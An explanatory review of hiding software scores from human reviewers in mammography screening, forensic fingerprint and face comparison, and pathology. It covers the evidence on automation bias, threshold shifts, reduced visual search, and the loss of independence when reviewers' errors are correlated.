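# Hiding model scores from human reviewers: effects on independent judgement, accuracy and workload

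## What it means to hide a model's score from a reviewer

In breast cancer screening, a radiologist may read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, with a software rating displayed beside it. The commercial program Transpara, for example, rates examinations from 1 to 10. To do this, it first scores each suspicious region of the images from 1 to 100, and any region at 60 or above gives the whole examination a 10, according to Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that the scale spreads a screening population roughly evenly over its ten values, so about one woman in ten gets a 10. The rating is not a probability of cancer, and most women with a 10 do not have breast cancer.

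The radiologist has to choose between sending the woman back to routine screening and recalling her for further tests. The radiologist is the *reviewer*, a person who judges a case that a model has also assessed. The 10 is the *score*. Scores can be numbers, categories, flags or recommendations, and are easy to convert from one form to another. The reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* turned a different product's 0-to-100 abnormality score into a flag by using a threshold of 40. The *final decision*, which the radiologist does not necessarily make alone, is whether the woman gets a recall letter.

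Judges, child-protection workers and forensic examiners also see such scores. *Blinding* means keeping the score from reviewers while they form a judgement. Its advocates fear that seeing the score of 10 changes how a reviewer reads the images, but an obvious objection is that the score may be right.

### Who sees what, and when

The main arrangements come down to four.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees at first | When the score appears | Who settles the case |
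|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent display | The case and the score | From the start | The reviewer |
| Hide-then-reveal | The case alone | After the reviewer records a first opinion | The reviewer, who may revise |
| Separate reading | The case alone | Not during the reading; a third party may see it later | A fixed rule, a third reader or a panel |
| Full withholding | The case alone | Never | The reviewer, or reviewers, without the model |

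*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both concurrent display and hide-then-reveal in an experiment with veterinary radiologists. In the "one-step" version, the radiologist saw a dog's X-ray next to the software's confidence in each of 33 possible findings, with a red triangle beside every finding at 60% or more. In the "two-step" version, the percentages and triangles were hidden at first. The radiologist entered provisional answers, then clicked a button to see the software's figures. They could then change any answer before going on to the next dog, but could not return to earlier dogs.

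The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, defines the same pair. In a concurrent read, the software's output is available at any time during the interpretation. In "second reader" use, the output appears only after the clinician has finished a conventional reading. The term "second reader" can be misleading, because in breast screening it normally refers to a second person.

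Hide-then-reveal can also work in only one direction. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German system with a "safety net". The radiologist reads first. If the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. A radiologist who already finds the images suspicious gets no alert, so the reveal can only change a reading from unsuspicious to suspicious.

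A trial in Leeds called LIBRA is a clear example of separate reading. ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes the steps. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. The trial team then compares all three results. If all three are "no recall", the review ends. In every other case, including unanimous votes to recall, the mammogram goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a panel makes the decision. The arbitrators do see the software's result.

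The other half of the Leeds women are an example of full withholding, because the software did not analyse their mammograms until the team had finished collecting cases. In the German study, the software computed a result for every woman, but a radiologist who chose the ordinary viewing program never saw it. Withholding of this sort is mostly a research tool, since it produces human decisions that the model could not have influenced.

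Real workflows mix these arrangements. EDITH, a randomised trial of nearly 700,000 women, has begun recruiting in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes the trial's three groups. In the first, two experts read the images without software. In the second, an expert reads first and the software replaces the second reader. In the third, the software rates the images first, and its result is available to the experts when they read. One expert reads images with a low rating and two read those with a high rating, while a very high rating always sends the images to arbitration. In all three groups, at least two people make the final decision about cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*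 (2026).

Reviewers can also infer something about a hidden score from how cases are handled. The German system tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination therefore knows, before looking at the images, that the model did not rate it among the least suspicious, even though the alert is still hidden. The same problem arises whenever the score determines how many people read a case, or in what order, unless the designers disguise the routing.

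### Terms, with small numbers

According to the round figures in the LIBRA entry, the English screening programme recalls about 4 in 100 women for tests, and 1 of those 4 has cancer. Out of 1,000 women screened, that means 40 are recalled and 10 of them have cancer. The *recall* rate is 4%. The *positive predictive value* of recall, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

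Suppose two more of the 1,000 women have a cancer that nobody spotted. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the process catches, here 10 out of 12, or about 83%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Of the 988 women without cancer, 958 were cleared and 30 were called back for tests, so specificity is about 97%. The positive predictive value is still only 25% because women without cancer far outnumber those with it, so even a low error rate among them produces 30 false alarms, compared with 10 cancers found.

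Suppose that, among the same thousand women, both readers want to recall 30 and only one reader wants to recall another 30. The disputed 30 go to arbitration, and the arbitrator recalls 10 of them, bringing the total to 40. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. In the programme studied in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbitrator saw both earlier decisions and could have been the second reader of the same examination.

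A visible score may lead to *automation bias*, which is following a machine's output in place of one's own examination of the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Researchers cannot directly observe whether someone has skipped that examination, so they use indirect measures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted a response as automation bias when it matched the software's wrong suggestion. If the software is wrong on 10 mammograms and a trainee gives the same wrong answer on 4, the count is 4 out of 10. This measure is useful but rough, because the trainee might have made one of those mistakes without any help, in which case the software accounts for 3.

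*Anchoring* happens when a value seen early pulls a later judgement towards it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would put the chance of cancer at 20%. If shown a figure of 70% first, the same radiologist might study the images just as carefully but settle on 40%. Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't depend on laziness, and it can make a judgement better or worse depending on where the anchor lies. People can also anchor on their own opinions. Fogliato and colleagues point to evidence that people give their earlier analyses too much weight and revise them too little when new information arrives. Under hide-then-reveal, the anchor may therefore be the reviewer's own first answer.

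### Where the practice comes from

Blinding was in use before software scores existed. In a blinded clinical trial, the patients, and often the doctors who assess them, do not know who received the drug or the placebo, so their expectations cannot bias the assessment. The blinding is temporary, and the researchers match patients to treatments once the assessments are in.

Breast screening has used a similar precaution in routine work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Earlier editions also advised keeping the first reader's decision from the second, but the edition current in 2021 advised this only for research, according to Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Blinding guards against what radiologists call "alliterative error", in which one reader repeats another's mistake after seeing it. In England,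 blinding is a setting in the screening software. When it is on, the second reader sees the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. However, the first reader chooses the setting, the second can change it, and anyone with time to look can still find the opinion in the paper notes.

Forensic examiners often learn things about a case, such as a confession, that have no bearing on whether two samples match. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter on DNA evidence, notes that people tend to interpret data in line with their expectations and argues that this distortion is most likely when the data are ambiguous. Dror, Thompson and colleagues extended the letter's proposal in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). Their procedure, "linear sequential unmasking", requires the examiner to analyse and document the trace from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's reference sample, and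 limits later changes to that first analysis.

*How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019) summarises an April 2019 report in which William Thompson compared several such methods. These correspond quite well to the arrangements for scores. Sequential unmasking is hide-then-reveal. In the "case manager" model, one staff member knows the whole case and gives the examiner only what the analysis requires, which is full withholding of the rest. Blind re-examination, where a second examiner repeats key judgements, is a form of separate reading.

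The comparison is limited because an examiner does not need to know about the confession to compare two DNA profiles, whereas a model's score is usually an estimate of what the reviewer is trying to judge. The score is therefore more like the reference sample than the confession. The reviewer may well need it, and the open question is when they should see it.

### Three aims that come apart

People who favour hiding the score may want an independent opinion, a more accurate final decision, or a meaningful human check on the model. These goals are different, but people often treat an argument for one as an argument for all three.

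A reviewer's opinion is independent of the model's score if the reviewer formed it without knowing the score. A bad reviewer can be as independent as a good one. If a radiologist who has not seen the model's score of 10 also finds the images suspicious, the clinic gains information beyond the score itself, whereas a radiologist who has seen the score may be agreeing because of it.

Accuracy concerns the outcome, however the people and the software reached it. EDITH's designers would consider one additional cancer found per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and they will tolerate up to two additional recalls per 1,000. A trial can show which pathway does better on those measures without showing whether any reader judged independently. In *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) write that AI is likely to benefit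 mammographic screening but that nobody yet knows the best way to introduce it.

A human check requires a person who can catch the model's mistake in the case at hand and change the result. That person needs the score, some reason to doubt it, and the authority to overrule it. The European society's recommendations let radiologists accept or overrule the software without explaining why in their report. This authority is easy to grant, but it doesn't ensure a check, because a radiologist who accepts every score has as much of it as one who weighs each score against the images. Without explanations, the two also leave similar records.

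Accuracy, independent judgement and checking the model's individual answers can conflict. Suppose a model is right on 95 cases out of 100, and a reviewer working alone is right on 85. Under concurrent display, a reviewer who simply copies the score will be right 95 times, ten more than when working alone, but will offer no independent opinion and catch none of the model's five errors. Under full withholding, the reviewer is fully independent and right 85 times, but cannot object to a score that never appears. There is therefore no check on the individual case either, though someone could later compare the two sets of answers and learn where the model tends to fail.

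Hide-then-reveal records the reviewer's independent first opinion. Its effect on accuracy depends entirely on how the reviewer revises that opinion after seeing the score. A reviewer who never changes an answer stays at 85, and one who always adopts the model's answer ends at 95 but no longer checks the model. To do better than the model, the reviewer has to keep their own answer on some of the five cases the model gets wrong and defer to it on most of the others, without being told which are which.

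Separate reading protects independence only until the results are combined, and what happens then depends on the rule for combining them. If every woman flagged by either the reader or the software is recalled, no human can overrule a false alarm. LIBRA and the study by Lehnen and colleagues avoid this by sending such cases to human arbitrators. The arbitrators see the software's result when they decide, so it can still influence them even though it was hidden from the first readers.

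## How a visible score, rank or flag changes judgement

An arbitrator who sees that the software rated a mammogram 10 may recall a woman they would otherwise have sent home. The rating may raise the arbitrator's estimate of the chance of cancer before they look closely at the images. Or it may leave that estimate unchanged but make a fainter sign seem enough for a recall. It may also change which parts of the images the arbitrator looks at, and for how long.

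Most studies record only the final answer, so they cannot separate these routes, but the difference matters for blinding. If a score mainly does harm by cutting the search short, a reviewer who has already finished searching can look at it with little risk. If the score shifts the estimate or the threshold for saying yes, it will do so whenever it appears, and whether that does harm depends on how good the score is and how much weight the reviewer gives it.

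### A shifted starting estimate

This route is easiest to study when the reviewer's answer is a number, because researchers can measure how far it moves. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the change from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In the earlier example of anchoring, a score of 70% moved the radiologist's estimate from 20% to 40%, which is 20 points out of a possible 50, or a weight of 0.4.

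Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this idea to 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with a program's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a working program and were very accurate on about half the images and well off on many of the others.

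When the experts had the program's estimate, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues then modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's own first estimate and the program's. The expert's estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the program's 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

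A weight of 0.44 is not clearly too high. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but moving halfway is a good policy if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as they are. A better sign of bias is that the experts also moved towards the program, though less far, on images where its estimate was worse than their own. The weights probably overstate the program's influence, though. No group repeated the images without the program, and the experts' second estimates would have differed somewhat from their first anyway. Those second estimates would also have agreed with the program's to some extent even if the experts had ignored it, because both track the true percentage.

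Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts switched sides of a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side alone switched to the wrong side when the program was also wrong. They report this as the rate of automation bias. In another 29 cases, the expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one when the program was also correct. Harmful switches at this cut-off therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones, even though the average error fell. The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the program was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must be higher among cases where this kind of error was possible.

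Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 in 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. The mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition this is only suggestive. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied on the program more when they were short of time, and that those with more experience relied on it less.

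### A shifted threshold

Many reviewers have to make yes-or-no decisions. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes, whereas a simple count of errors combines the two.

For example, an officer might compare 200 pairs of photographs, of which 100 show the same person and 100 show different people. The true matches look more alike to the officer on average, but the two groups overlap, so the officer has to choose a threshold of similarity above which to answer "same". With one such threshold, the officer might answer "same" for 84 of the true matches and, wrongly, for 16 of the other pairs.

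If the officer starts to accept a lower level of similarity, true matches rise from 84 to about 93 and false matches from 16 to about 31. The officer can still tell faces apart as well as before, but is more willing to say "same". A distracted officer might instead go from 84 true matches and 16 false ones to 69 and 31, making as many false matches as the first officer but also missing more true ones.

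The theory puts numbers on this by assuming that the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Let H be the share of true matches that the officer calls "same", F the share of non-matches that the officer calls "same", and z(p) the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lies. Then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

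For the original officer, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. The more lenient officer still has a d′ of 2, but c has dropped to −0.5. The distracted officer has a c of 0 and a d′ of only 1.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used these measures to test an explanation for an earlier result. Fysh and Bindemann had found that labels such as "same" or "different" next to a pair of faces changed people's accuracy, and suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, labels should lower d′.

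Howard and colleagues recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who gave wrong answers about pairs of celebrity photographs. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain they were different people to absolutely certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. A second group also saw a decision said to come from a computer, and a third saw one said to come from a human. The decision was either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange. Each pair had the green label for half of the volunteers who saw decisions and the orange label for the other half, so the labels did not indicate whether the faces matched.

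| Label on the pair | True matches called "same" | Non-matches called "same" | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the volunteers' threshold, so they needed less similarity to answer "same" when the label read "same" and more when it read "different". Discrimination did not change detectably. It was slightly lower with the "same" label, but the margins of error overlapped, and a measure covering the whole rating scale hardly differed between the conditions. Volunteers may have paid slightly less attention, but that cannot be the main explanation for the shift.

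On average, the label changed a pair's rating by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", but that applies to thresholds near the middle of the scale.

Overall accuracy was also almost the same with and without labels, at 73% to 75%, but only because good and bad effects cancelled out. A rough calculation from the rates in the table, assuming equal numbers of matches and non-matches, puts the volunteers' accuracy at about 77.5% if every label had been correct, 70.5% if every label had been wrong, and 75.5% without labels. Moving the threshold towards a label is therefore sensible when the labels are usually right, and the experiment does not show that the volunteers would be mistaken to do it with a good face-recognition system. In this experiment, however, they did it with worthless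 labels and without any feedback that might have warned them.

The label moved volunteers' answers by almost the same amount whether it was attributed to a person or a computer, even though more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than distrusted a computer's (18% compared with 8%). This may not hold for professionals, since *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from software as a wrong one from a colleague. In a follow-up to Howard's experiment, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, the algorithm's decision influenced reviewers more when masks covered part of the face. The reviewers were just as confident as before, which suggests that people may not notice how much they rely on the label.

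### Reduced search

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in breast imaging, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The experiment could not show whether the radiologists had stopped examining the images.

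*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Each gap may combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The figures also don't show how the harm came about, since a radiologist could study every part of the image and still defer to the suggestion. Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to learn more.

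Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme judged the same 60 cases with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged the cases without AI while a tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later, they used Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100. The screen displayed any region that scored 10 or more. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that Lunit had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 women without cancer. It had correctly marked another 26 cancers and left six normal cases clear.

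Readers became much less accurate when the program missed a cancer, but not when it raised a false alarm. On the 14 missed cancers, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the program. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Most readers working alone had wrongly wanted to recall most of these women, and they recalled fewer of them when the program had marked something.

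A low score can reassure readers, which may explain why false alarms can make them more accurate. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a normal mammogram on which the program marked two regions at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it without the program, but only two did with it. The study counted this as a false alarm because the scores passed the cut-off of 10, but a reader may reasonably take "10%" to mean that there is probably nothing there.

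The results would also fit a shift in the readers' threshold for recall. If they became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, they would miss more of the unmarked cancers and clear more of the healthy women. Some of the change could also come from seeing the cases again, since everyone read them without the program first.

The gaze data suggest less searching, but the changes were small. On the cancers that the program missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the program and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. In comments quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. However, it is hard to see how such a small change could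 explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14, unless the missing fixations were mostly ones that would have landed on the cancers.

The ten readers had little experience of working with AI, and almost a quarter of their cases were cancers that the program had missed. Such cancers are far rarer in real screening, so the study is weak evidence of how many women would be harmed, but better evidence of what happens once the program has missed a cancer.

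Reviewers can search less of an image and still judge it better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (July 2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the region of the lesion instead of 4.4. They also became better at separating cancers from normal cases, with the area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination) rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers told DOTmed, a trade news site, that low scores seemed to reassure the radiologists and high ones made them look harder. This is efficient as long as the program marks the right places, but when it misses a cancer, relying on it takes attention away from the part of the image that needs it.

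Marking an image doesn't always narrow the search. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, boxes around suspicious areas made radiologists take longer and look at more of the lungs. False alarms can also do harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 normal readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software raised a false alarm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The finding that a falsely clean result is more dangerous than a false alarm comes from experienced breast readers using one display, so designers of other systems shouldn't assume it applies to theirs.

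### Position and score in fingerprint searches

A program often shows the reviewer several signals at once, and hiding only one may have little effect. Fingerprint searches are a good place to study this. An examiner enters a *latent mark*, usually a partial print from a crime scene, into an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS). The system searches a database and returns a list of the most similar prints, ranked by similarity, with a score for each. The examiner then compares the candidates with the mark by eye and declares each one a match, a non-match or inconclusive.

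Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, manipulated both the order and the scores. Their 23 participants were qualified examiners who received the test lists as part of their normal casework and did not know about the study. This is a great strength, because people who know they are in an experiment on bias may not believe the information they are given.

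The first experiment used 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Across the 23 examiners, that came to 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. Dror and Wertheim added the true match to some lists, either first, near the top, near the bottom or last, so different examiners saw the same two prints in different positions. Most lists contained no match, as is usual in real searches. The examiners had to compare every candidate, even if they had already found a match.

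The true match's position in the list had no clear effect on how often examiners missed it overall. They missed it 26.2% of the time when it came first, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% when it came last. But they spent longer on it when it came first, and errors were more common in faster comparisons. When Dror and Wertheim took time into account, they found that examiners making quick comparisons were more likely to miss a match further down the list than one at the top. In slow comparisons, position made little difference.

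False identifications were rare, with 49 in total, but clustered in the first two places. In 37 of them, the examiner had declared two or more matches on a list that could contain only one, probably by clicking the wrong button. The remaining 12 also came mainly from the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim attach particular importance to lists where the examiner chose a wrong print although the true match was further down. This happened four times on the 20-candidate lists, but all four were among the possible misclicks. The clustering might also reflect similarity rather than position, because the wrong prints at the top of an ordinary ranked list are the ones that look most like the mark, and examiners might have confused them with it in any position.

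In the second experiment, Dror and Wertheim stretched the range of the scores on some lists, so that the highest scores stood out more. This did not change the overall rate of missed matches. A third experiment varied both position and scores, and neither had an overall effect on misses. Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank influences examiners more than scores do.

That is probably the best short summary, but the evidence is less clear than it suggests. Examiners in the third experiment spent longer on candidates with higher scores, so they had not ignored the numbers. The experiment also failed to reproduce the effect of position on viewing time, which is central to the argument about rank. A more complicated analysis found that position, scores and time interacted, but partly in the opposite direction to what Dror and Wertheim had predicted. The scores may have had less influence because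 they were hard to interpret. They ran into the thousands, and 2,900 means little without a scale, whereas "first out of 20" is easy to understand.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, used scores that were much easier to read. In their online study, 149 members of the public each compared a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates, whose "biometric confidence scores" were 98, 90 and 84 out of 100. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, and none of the candidates was the robber.

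The participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as the most similar to the robber, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, followed by the 90 at 3.58 and the 84 at 3.20. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. This fits a possibility Dror and Wertheim describe in their report, that a bias can change how someone weighs the evidence without changing it enough to alter their answer.

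Even the effect on ratings may not come from the scores. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had the score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so participants may have favoured whichever face came first. Many of them were also not paying close attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check about what they had seen. In a parallel task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random biographical details. The candidate described as having past convictions for similar crimes received 51.2% of the identifications, about twice as many as either of the others. This suggests that a score may not be the most important thing to hide, although it doesn't prove that biographical details are more persuasive than scores, because the two tasks used different faces.

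*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* compared people who saw only a face-recognition system's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") with people who also saw a similarity score. Those who saw only the verdict quickly became more willing to answer "match", so they missed more mismatches. The shift was smaller and slower among those who also saw the score. Hiding the score but still showing the verdict may therefore be worse than showing both.

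### What leaks when the number is hidden

The most obvious way to reveal a model's output after hiding its scores is through list order, because a list sorted from most to least similar still shows the ranking. Colour can also reveal the output, as with the green and orange in Howard's experiment or the red triangles that Fogliato and colleagues placed beside a dog's X-ray. These cues are easy to remove once someone has noticed them.

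Queues are harder to deal with because they are part of how an office organises its work. In the German screening programme, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists first read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this partly because the panel that discusses doubtful cases could display everyone's annotations more easily if all the readers had used the same viewer. These radiologists were sorting their work by the model's output before opening any images, so the examinations read with and without AI support were no longer comparable, and the researchers had to change their analysis.

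The Dutch national police have a similar problem despite their careful blinding. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe how the system removes names and case details and keeps examiners from seeing each other's work. When an examiner finds a possible match, the mark moves to a separate queue, where two more examiners check it independently, without seeing the earlier conclusion. But only marks with a possible match enter that queue, so both examiners can infer that a colleague has already found one.

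When a model decides which cases a human will see, the referral itself is evidence about the case. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are true ones, and a model refers 100 cases for review, including 9 of the true ones. A reviewer who knows how referral works can put the chance that a referred case is true at 9% instead of 1% before opening the file. The referral has given the reviewer most of the information that a simple flag would have.

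Reviewers may pick this up even if nobody explains the system to them. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* reports that people miss more matches when matches are rare and raise more false alarms when they are common. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, participants made more errors on the less frequent kind of pair when the split was 80 to 20. A reviewer whose queue contains only flagged cases will probably learn to expect a certain share of true ones and adjust their threshold to fit.

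The remedy is to mix in cases the model did not flag. In the example, adding 100 randomly chosen unflagged cases would reduce the share of true cases in the queue from 9% to less than 5%. It would also double the reviewers' work, and almost all the added cases would be negative.

### Removing scores and shuffling lists

A simpler proposal for fingerprint searches is to remove the scores and put the candidates in random order. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police are considering this, but say it needs more research. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same for face recognition as the most cautious option. The change would be technically easy, but Dror and Wertheim, whose study is the main evidence that order matters, write that it is "far from clear" whether the change is warranted.

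Their hesitation is reasonable because the ranking is usually informative. Gibb and Riemen consider an accurate system in which 95% of the matches that examiners find are ranked first. They warn that examiners might pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. But shuffling the candidates in such a system would also discard a lot of information.

Shuffling the list adds comparisons only when examiners can stop once they have found a match, as some offices allow. For example, the match might be first on a list of 20 in 95% of cases and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the remaining places. An examiner would then reach it after an average of 1.5 comparisons on the ranked list and 10.5 on a shuffled one. Shuffling adds no comparisons if the examiner has to compare all 20 anyway, as in Dror and Wertheim's study, or if there is no match to find, as in many searches.

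Shuffling the list may still reduce accuracy. Examiners in the first experiment spent extra time on the top candidate, and longer viewing was associated with fewer misses. With an accurate ranking, that extra time goes to the print most likely to be the match. Shuffling would spread it evenly, which should help examiners find the few matches that the system ranks low but could lead them to miss more of the many that it ranks first. Nobody in these studies has measured which effect is larger. Dror and Wertheim varied the true match's position in the list, so their results cannot show how well examiners do with a ranking that is usually right.

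Shuffling also cannot hide that the system chose every print on the list. Trying to hide this would be a mistake, because a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the mark. In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield as the source of a fingerprint in the Madrid bombing investigation. It had found his print, which was unusually similar, by searching a database of tens of millions. An examiner who knows that a candidate came from such a search has good reason to require more similarity before declaring a match than if detectives had already suspected the person on other grounds.

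## What an independent judgement adds, in numbers

A second opinion is useful only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. If one guesses too high and the other too low, their average will probably be closer to the truth than either guess. If both guess too high by the same amount, averaging does not reduce the error. A visible score makes shared errors more likely, and simple formulas show how much this reduces the benefit of a second opinion.

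### Averaging estimates

Suppose each pathologist's estimates are right on average, with errors of variance s². Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if one pathologist's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if the errors always match. Adding the two estimates adds their variances plus twice their covariance, rs², and halving the sum divides the variance by four:

variance of the average = (s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

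If each pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, averaging two independent estimates reduces it to 8.5. If the correlation (r) between the two pathologists' errors is 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 10.4, and if r is 1, it stays at 12.

For n judges, the variance of the average is s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of s²/m, so setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

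m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Two judges with a correlation r of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent ones. Each additional judge adds less, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives an upper limit of 1/r on the effective number of judges. With r at 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones. The formula requires that all judges be equally noisy and every pair have the same correlation.

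Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven model families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

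These formulas apply when somebody else averages the opinions, but a reviewer who sees the score does some averaging too. A reviewer who moves halfway towards an independent and equally noisy score ends up at the average of the two, with a variance of s²/2, so hiding the score would gain nothing. But if a laboratory treats that final estimate as independent and averages it with the score again, the score gets three quarters of the weight and the variance rises to 0.625s².

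Reviewers can also double-count evidence outside the laboratory. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues model a reviewer and an AI system that each average clues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the reviewer already has. The reviewer in the model treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it is not, an error called "correlation neglect".

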